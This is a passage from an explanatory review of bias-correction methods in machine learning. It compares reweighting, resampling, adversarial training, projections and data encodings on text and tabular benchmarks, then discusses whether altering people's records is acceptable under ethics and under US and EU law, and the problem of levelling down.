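No method had both the smallest gap and the highest accuracy on the biographies. Down-sampling had a smaller gap than the adversaries but lower accuracy, and the weights that balance all combinations had an even smaller gap and even lower accuracy. The equal-opportunity weights did worse than the adversaries on both measures. Down-sampling did better than those weights even though it kept only about 37,000 of the 257,000 biographies. It kept so few because the profession with the most uneven gender split limits the sample size. Only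 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so a balanced sample can contain at most 366 dietitians, or 14% of them. To preserve the mix of professions, the method then cuts every other profession to 14% as well.

Han and colleagues rank the methods by a single score, where lower is better. They divide each method's accuracy by the best accuracy that any method reached, do the same for 100 minus the gap, and take the distance from the ideal point where both ratios equal 1. For the biographies, down-sampling scores 0.057 and three adversaries score 0.076. But this score gives a point of accuracy about the same weight as a point of gap. If accuracy counted twice as much, the scores would be 0.085 and 0.081, and the adversaries would come first.

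Two further experiments on the tweets suggest that balancing the labels exactly is not the best correction. When Han and colleagues used weights that made the skew 40% instead of 50%, reversing the original skew slightly, the gap fell from 21.5 to 11.3 and accuracy rose to 74.5%. They chose 40% based on results on the test data, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Combining weights with INLP reduced the gap to 15.7, compared with 21.5 for weights alone and 33.8 for INLP alone.

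The weights still had an effect even though the network had 782,000 parameters, about eight per training tweet. A version with 2.9 million parameters gave nearly the same result. Training stopped when validation results no longer improved, which probably kept the weights' effect from fading as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

### Changing the skew

Comparisons on one version of a dataset can mislead if a method happens to suit that version. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, therefore tested eight methods while varying the skew in the training data and keeping the test data fixed. They mixed the original distribution $P$ of labels and groups with a balanced one, $Q$:

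$$P' = (1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\,Q.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the data keep their original skew, at $\alpha = 1$ they are balanced, and at $\alpha = 2$ the skew is reversed. The share of women among nurses is 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively.

Which method did best depended on the task:

- On the tweets, weights were among the most reliable. When the share of happy tweets varied, only two methods kept their accuracy: weights, and a penalty on the differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. The unmodified model and INLP were the most sensitive to how strongly dialect and mood were linked.
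- On the biographies, adversaries gave the fairest predictions when only the gender mix within professions varied. An adversary that ignores the label isn't affected by there being 28 of them, whereas balancing methods have to divide the data into 56 cells.
- On a regression task, predicting how positive a Facebook post is, INLP did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the unmodified model and 0.64 for weights, and they were also the most even across male and female authors. Han and colleagues suspect that a linear method suited the small dataset and that the larger networks overfitted.

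The regression result also shows how balancing methods can fail. Ratings are continuous, so Han and colleagues had to sort them into bands before balancing the data. Some combinations of band and gender were then so rare that down-sampling left almost no data, and the resulting model's predictions had no correlation with the ratings.

Even an ordinary model trained on balanced tweets was less fair than one trained with a 40% skew. This agrees with the earlier experiment on weights and means the uneven mix of labels was not the only source of the gap.

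### Does hiding the attribute make predictions fairer?

Methods such as INLP and adversarial training are based on the assumption that a classifier will treat groups more equally if its representation reveals less about group membership. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022), by the same team as the systematic evaluation, tests this assumption. *Representational fairness* is how hard it is to recover the sensitive attribute from the representation, and *empirical fairness* is how similar the quality of predictions is across groups. According to *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024), Shen, Han and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the two.

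This is consistent with the theorem that a representation independent of the attribute guarantees parity for every classifier. The text experiments measure differences in true positive rates, which parity doesn't control, and none of the methods makes the representation fully independent of gender. Hiding gender across all biographies is also different from hiding it among the biographies of nurses. As the LEACE example with job applicants showed, equalising the averages of all men and all women can push apart men and women who have the same label.

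The reverse can happen too, because a classifier doesn't have to use everything in its representation. Similarly, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a language model's associations between, say, a gender and prestigious job titles can be independent of unequal performance. Researchers often probe models for such associations and present the result as a matter of fairness.

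Some of the strongest evidence comes from models that received the sensitive attribute as an input. Han, Baldwin and Cohn gave their network each tweet's dialect group and a separate component for each race. Trained on the skewed tweets without weights, this network had a gap of 65.2, about twice that of the unmodified model. With weights, its gap was 13.8, smaller than that of the three adversaries trained to remove race altogether.

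Eshuijs and colleagues ran a similar test on the biographies, starting from a classifier trained with equal-opportunity weights:

| Representation | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 7.1 |
| With gender added as an explicit input | 80.2% | 7.2 |
| After mean projection, which hides gender from linear classifiers | 80.0% | 7.4 |

These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Mean projection without weights left a gap of 13.9. In these experiments, group information in the representation mattered a great deal when group and label were correlated in the training data, but hardly at all once weights had removed that correlation.

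### The same tasks with different tuning

Eshuijs and colleagues also reran the main methods on the tweets and biographies. They proposed a reinforcement learning method, in which a model learns from rewards, and included reweighting as a baseline. They tuned each method and kept the version with the best combined score on validation data.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Time | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Time |
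|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.0% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 72.3% | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| INLP | 80.2% | 9.7 | 50.1 | 63.5% | 24.1 | 3.6 |
| Mean projection | 81.1% | 13.9 | 2.6 | 71.8% | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Several adversaries | 80.8% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 75.6% | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Down-sampling | 79.2% | 8.4 | 1.7 | 75.4% | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| Equal-opportunity weights | 80.1% | 7.1 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 11.4 | 1.0 |

On the biographies, reweighting had reached 75.7% accuracy with a gap of 13.9. With the same formula, it now reached 80.1% with a gap of 7.1. INLP's accuracy rose by almost ten points, and the adversaries' gap fell by a third. Han and colleagues had acknowledged that INLP and the three adversaries could do better with more tuning.

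Part of the difference probably comes from how each team chose its settings. Han and colleagues picked the model with the smallest gap among those whose accuracy was above a threshold. For reweighting on the biographies, this threshold was only 73.7% on the validation data, so the rule allowed a large loss of accuracy. Eshuijs and colleagues considered accuracy and the gap together. They also used a slightly different summary of each biography, taken from the same language model, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

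The ranking differed from the earlier one. Reweighting now did better than down-sampling on the biographies. On the tweets, reweighting, down-sampling and adversarial training performed too similarly to rank. On the biographies, reweighting gave a gap 1.4 points smaller than adversarial training did, and accuracy 0.7 points lower.

Training times also differed between the two studies. On the tweets, adversarial training took 109 times as long as training the unmodified model in the earlier study and 5.7 times as long in this one. On the biographies, INLP went from 6 times as long to 50 times. These ratios depend on how often the adversary trains and how many rounds of projection INLP runs. Reweighting took about as long as ordinary training in both studies, because it only multiplies each record's loss by a number.

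### Recent benchmarks on tables

The most recent comparisons return to tables of personal records. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, built a benchmark called FairPrep for methods that change the training data. It uses the versions of these methods in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. Oldfield and colleagues mostly report what each method does to the data before anyone trains a classifier on it:

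| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Calmon and colleagues' map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, positive labels | 11,687 of 48,842 | 11,687 | 4,664 | 12,330 |
| Parity gap | 19.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS, positive labels | 2,795 of 5,278 | 2,795 | 161 | 2,793 |
| Parity gap | 13.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| German credit, positive labels | 700 of 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 694 |
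| Parity gap | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

The prototype method labeled every applicant in the German data a good credit risk. These labels have no parity gap, but a classifier can't learn anything from them. On Census Income, the method removed 60% of the positive labels, and women's rate of positive labels was still 60% of men's, well below the 80% rule's threshold.

A likely cause is that the toolkit replaces the recorded labels with the method's own predictions. Strong pressure to use every prototype equally often can push everyone's score towards the average. In the German data 70% of the labels are positive, so a cut-off of one half then makes everyone positive. Zemel and colleagues instead intended a vendor to train on the encodings with its own recorded labels. The result is therefore evidence against this implementation and its settings more than against encodings in general.

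The zeros for reweighing are also uninformative, since the formula guarantees them. So are the results for the disparate impact remover, which left every figure in the table unchanged because it edits only features and these figures depend only on labels. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from the lack of change that the remover is too weak, which does not follow. The paper's only classifier results are for reweighing on Census Income with logistic regression. Over a range of cut-offs, the parity gap stayed closer to zero with weights than without them, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was about the same.

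Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested the classifiers themselves, training them on synthetic records from a generator that satisfies *differential privacy*. Such a generator adds noise so that changing any one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. They used 12 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 20, three kinds of classifier, 20 random seeds and four datasets: Census Income, COMPAS, incomes in Utah, and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They also ran each method on the original records, and measured all results on real test records.

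They compared eight methods from the same toolkit. Three prepare the data, two are versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and three adjust the finished classifier's decisions. Among the methods that prepare the data:

- **Reweighing** was the steadiest. It reliably narrowed the parity gap with a moderate loss of accuracy, but it did less for the gap in true positive rates.
- **Prototype encodings** came closest to parity, often with a gap near zero, and lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS they sometimes put everyone in the same class, so that no classifier could be trained.
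- **The disparate impact remover** changed little. The benchmark turns categories such as occupation into arbitrary whole numbers, and the remover needs values with a meaningful order, so it had little chance to work.

Adjusting the decisions afterwards often did better than any of these. The two best methods of this kind either change decisions close to the cut-off or change them at random with chosen probabilities, in ways that depend on the person's group. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result by

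$$S = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,(1-U)^2 + \tfrac12\,m^2},$$

where $U$ is accuracy or another measure of performance and $m$ is a fairness gap. In 72.8% of 11,088 matched comparisons, the better of the two had a lower score than the best data-preparation method. The average advantage was 0.02. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, that is about the benefit of cutting a gap from 12 points to 4.

The advantage is real in this setting, but it is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because they all come from four datasets. Noisy training data may also favour methods applied to the finished classifier. More importantly, these methods require each new person's group membership when a decision is made. Kamiran and Calders ruled out using that information, and reweighing doesn't need it.

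### How far the results carry over

The evidence against encodings on tabular data is narrower than it looks. FairPrep and Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark use the same toolkit, whose only encoder is the prototype method from 2013. Neither tests adversarial encoders or later encoders with certificates, such as *FARE*. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also ran the encoder with its default settings, although the weights on its three objectives determine how much accuracy it gives up for parity. They did tune logistic regression, because it performed badly with its defaults.

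In the rerun on tweets and biographies, changing the tuning moved the accuracy of the same weights by 4.4 points, which is more than the difference between weights and adversaries. A comparison that tunes one method more carefully than another therefore mostly measures the difference in tuning. Reweighing has no settings of its own, so it performs near its best in a benchmark that tunes nothing. This is partly a practical advantage and partly an artefact of the benchmark, since methods with several settings would look better with careful tuning.

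The tests also favour weights in other ways. All of them compare two groups at a time, and most have only two labels, so each cell (a combination of group and label) contains many people. The biographies have 56 cells, and adding two ethnic groups and three age bands would make 336, many of them empty. Han and colleagues warn in the systematic evaluation that resampling and reweighting may not be appropriate in such cases. Encoders and projections don't need examples in every cell, though an adversary also learns poorly about groups with few members.

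The models are small as well. The text experiments keep the language model fixed and train only the layers on top, and the tabular datasets have at most about 60,000 records. Nobody in these studies trained a large network until it memorised its training data, which is when example weights lose their effect.

Finally, the researchers in every study knew the task in advance, a practice that Pouget and colleagues criticise and the situation in which an encoder is least useful. To test what encoders are designed for, researchers would need to release one encoding, train classifiers on it for several tasks that its makers had not seen, and compare them with classifiers trained on the original records with new weights for each task. Some of the people training classifiers on the encoding should also try to discriminate.

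## Is it acceptable to alter people's records?

Some people object to altering records, however well the resulting classifier performs. Jiang and Nachum use this objection to argue for their own method, which reweights examples and leaves every label and feature unchanged. They write that changing labels or features is "a form of training on falsified data" and may have legal implications, citing a 2016 essay by Barocas and Selbst. They make a similar complaint about constrained training such as Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, which sometimes trains on reversed labels.

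*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) mainly argues that when past discrimination has tainted the data, there is often no obvious way to adjust the data to remove the taint. The right label is hard to find, because an employer that turned a woman down out of prejudice may never have had a fixed standard that shows what it would otherwise have decided. Barocas and Selbst do call one kind of correction legally disputed, but it is altering a model's results after training, for example by using separate cut-offs for men and women. They also warn that US employment law would seem to permit a model that reproduces old prejudice, as long as its predictions are accurate.

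The same difficulty applies to features. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature must correlate with group membership before it becomes worrying.

Reweighting has the same problem. Jiang and Nachum acknowledge that nobody can recover the true labels from biased ones without further assumptions, and their weights depend on such an assumption.

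### What a label states

The minus sign next to the woman in row 7 of the applicants' table correctly records that the employer rejected her, but a classifier that screens applicants uses it as a label for unsuitability, which may be false. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose historical labels only partly represent the task it wants a model to learn, and a hospital survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. Few people would say that correcting for that interviewer falsifies the records.

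Jiang and Nachum's own model of the biased labeller supports this reply, because in it the original records are the false ones.

But relabelling brings the data nearer the truth only if it picks the right labels. If a share $p$ of the flipped labels were wrong, each flip changes the number of wrong labels by

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

on average, so more than half of the flipped labels must have been wrong. With 100 flips and $p = 0.6$, relabelling corrects 60 labels and spoils 40. Massaging chooses labels by a biased ranker's scores and never checks $p$.

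The objection to altering records is stronger for some datasets than for others. A hiring label records a judgement, which may be prejudiced. A label in Census Income records what a person told a survey about their income. Massaging that dataset relabels some low-earning women as high earners and an equal number of high-earning men as low earners. Nearly all the new labels misstate those people's incomes, even if the women deserved to earn more. COMPAS falls in between because its labels record arrests that happened, but arrests may be a poor guide to who committed crimes.

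Altered labels do less harm if nobody mistakes them for the real ones. Whoever prepares the data can keep the original labels, put the altered ones in a separate column and describe them as training targets. The danger is that someone later uses the altered column to study how much women earn.

### Encodings and weights

An encoding such as (0.31, −1.2) isn't a statement about a person, so it can't be false in the way that a changed label can. But a repaired test score can be false, because when the disparate impact remover replaces a woman's 56 with a 68, the 68 looks like a score she could have got.

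Nobody can check whether an encoding is correct. A woman who sees a wrong degree in her file can have it corrected, but she can't tell whether a value of 0.31 in her encoding is right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, and a low second number in an encoding is hardly a specific reason.

Reweighting leaves every record unchanged, but the weighted dataset no longer matches the population it came from. Among the ten applicants, rejected men make up 10% of the records but 20% of the total weight. The weights also depend explicitly on sex, since an accepted woman counts twice as much as an accepted man. Someone who objects to treating people differently by sex has as much reason to object to this as to a flipped label.

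For the people concerned, the two methods can have the same effect. The table shows the chance of acceptance that naive Bayes, without the sex column, gives to the two applicants whose labels massaging flips:

| Training data | Man in row 4 | Woman in row 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 54% |
| Reweighed | 44% | 69% |
| Massaged | 17% | 88% |

With a 50% cut-off, the classifiers from both corrections accept the same six people and reject the man. Reweighing leaves his record intact, but he would still not get the job if he applied again.

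### One person's record and a group's statistic

Massaging changes the label of the man in row 4 because of a gap between men and women, even though nobody has found that the employer was wrong to accept him. This seems to use one person to correct a statistic about others.

The idea of *individual fairness*, which comes from Dwork and colleagues, gives the objection a precise form. Similar people should get similar decisions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write it as

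$$d_P(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \le L\, d_F(x_i, x_j),$$

where $d_F$ measures how different two people's features are, $d_P$ how different their predictions are, and $L$ is a constant. A data-altering map meets a related condition if it changes the distance between any two people by at most some small amount. The disparate impact remover breaks this condition. In the earlier example, it moves a man and a woman who both scored 50 to 12 points apart, or 6 with half repair.

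Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain why such conflicts are hard to avoid. If a model's predictions differ between groups, any later adjustment to reach parity must depend on the group, so people whom the model had scored alike get different predictions. The exception is to give everyone the same prediction.

Changing only the training data is easier to defend. If the final classifier doesn't use the sex column, it gives the same answer to two new applicants who differ only in sex. The man in row 4 keeps his job, and nobody is entitled to a fixed amount of influence over a future model.

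If an applicant's label is changed to a rejection, the change can still count against him when he applies again. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar record would use his own altered record and reject him. Reweighing would leave that classifier's answer unchanged. Calmon and colleagues' limit on changes to individual records partly addresses the objection.

Individual fairness also depends on the measure of similarity. If a test underestimates women's ability, a man and a woman who both score 50 are not equally able, and treating them alike is unfair to the woman. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that, for this reason, individual fairness can preserve existing inequalities.

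### The law in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate impact from *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Correcting for disparate impact can itself count as disparate treatment.

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven held promotion exams for its firefighters in 2003, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the posts that were open. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. An employer may take such a race-based step, it held, only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that it is fair to people of every race. (Feldman and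 colleagues tried out their repair on these exam results.)

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on job discrimination, also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) imagines a city whose written test predicts success only for white candidates and whose field test predicts it only for others. If the city gave the written test 75% of the weight for white candidates and 25% for everyone else, it would violate Title VII despite its legitimate aims. A white candidate with 80 on the written test and 60 on the field test would get 75, while a non-white candidate with the same results would get 65.

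Those weights apply to a candidate's own exam, while reweighing applies weights to past records. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) argues that this kind of difference matters. It recommends using race in training and hiding it when the system makes decisions. It rejects hiding race from the system altogether, and finds that using race in both training and decisions would probably violate Title VII.

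Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, adds that US law doesn't forbid all awareness of race. Employers routinely collect demographic data, for example. The strict tests for affirmative action apply only once a practice counts as disparate treatment or as a racial classification. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, likewise propose a hiring method that takes bias into account and that they consider lawful.

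If these arguments are right, the legal line doesn't follow the one between altered and unaltered records:

| | Group needed only to prepare or train | Group needed for every new person |
|---|---|---|
| Records or encodings change | Massaging, *FARE*, LEACE | Disparate impact remover, Calmon and colleagues' map, prototype encodings |
| Records stay the same | Reweighing, resampling | Separate cut-offs |

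The methods in the right-hand column are riskier, including separate cut-offs, even though these alter nobody's record. *Ricci* concerned an exam rather than training data, so it supports the argument that the methods in the left-hand column are safe but does not settle the question. Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university's automatic bonus of 20 points for minority applicants. A court might consider a fixed weight per group similar, although the weight applies to old records rather than to applicants.

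Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give them low priority. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department dropped the disparate-impact rule from its civil rights regulations in June 2026. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped bringing such cases in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the FTC reasoned that these claims effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. That reasoning would count against group-dependent weights as much as against flipped labels.

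The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (October 2026). The 80% rule comes from those guidelines. Workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In lending, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association are challenging the consumer finance regulator's cuts to its fair-lending rules, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers on their side.

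The falsification charge also appears, in a new form, in proposed federal policy. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law, though truthful disclosure may avoid the problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the proposal carries out an executive order against state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

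State Attorneys General (2026) replied that AI models are not inherently unbiased, so removing unlawful bias is a feature. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the proposal would let the FTC decide which outputs are accurate enough. Because the proposal concerns outputs, a company would gain little protection by leaving its training records unaltered. A vendor that steers predictions by reweighting records would face much the same legal risk as one that steers them by changing labels, and the safest course for both is to disclose the steering.

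### The law in the European Union

European law addresses data preparation more directly. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to examine their data for bias and take measures against it. Training data must also be, as far as possible, free of errors in view of the intended purpose, and one could argue that a prejudiced label is an error.

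Correcting bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. Neither version specifies whether to correct bias by relabelling or reweighting.

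The conditions still favour some methods. A provider that needs each new applicant's ethnicity can't delete ethnicity from its system after training. Releasing weights can also reveal group membership. In the ten-applicant example, each combination of sex and outcome has a different weight, so anyone who sees a person's weight knows their sex. The same happens with ethnicity whenever base rates differ. A provider that must keep group membership from a vendor can't share records with reweighing weights attached, but it can share relabelled records or an encoding, as long as the remaining features don't reveal the group.

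The accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. Replacing the decision in an applicant's file with one the employer never made would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

Altering a separate training copy is easier to justify than altering the original records, because whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers are personal data, but that the candidate can't demand the correction of wrong answers, because the answers are meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. By the same logic, a hiring file should show what the employer decided, but a training target may serve a different purpose if the organisation documents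 that purpose.

### Levelling down

A classifier can also reach parity by treating one group worse and no group better. Derek Parfit, in his *levelling-down objection* to equality, asks whether blinding the sighted would be good in any respect because it makes them equal to the blind. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down because they measure only the gap between groups. Suppose a screening test detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it and 70% of the women. Equal opportunity holds if the test detects 90% of cases in both groups, but also if it detects 70% or 50% in both.

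They don't claim that levelling down can never be justified, but they find that researchers rarely report what would be needed to justify it. As a replacement, they propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require an acceptable level of performance for every group. If the minimum were 80%, the screening test would have to find more of the sick women and could keep finding 90% of the sick men.

The objection is strongest for goods that aren't scarce, such as a correct diagnosis. Missing a sick man's illness doesn't help any woman, whereas rejecting a man for one of an employer's six jobs frees a place for someone else.

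In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found widespread levelling down in image classifiers. Existing fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by making the classifier worse for every group, most of all for the group it had served best. A small model can't fit everyone, so a fairness method can make it trade errors in one group for errors in another. A large network already fits its training data, so it has few training errors to trade. Of the methods they tested, only their own, which adaptively adds artificial training examples, improved results for the disadvantaged groups.

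Reweighting can raise performance for the worst-off, as it did in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, but it is not guaranteed to. On the Communities and Crime data, Jiang and Nachum's weights targeting equal opportunity raised the error from 11.62% to 26.85%, while separate cut-offs violated equal opportunity less, with an error of 17.64%. When the target was parity and the classifier had no access to group membership, the weights raised the error on COMPAS from 31.21% to 42.64%.

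Levelling down occurs even among the ten applicants. Naive Bayes without the sex column accepts the same three women whether or not reweighing or massaging has corrected the data. The gap in acceptance rates between men and women closes only because the man in row 4 is no longer accepted.

A minimum acceptance rate for every group would prevent that, but someone has to choose the minimum. The uncorrected classifier accepts 80% of men and 60% of women, so it would meet a 60% minimum. It would still fail the 80% rule, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's.
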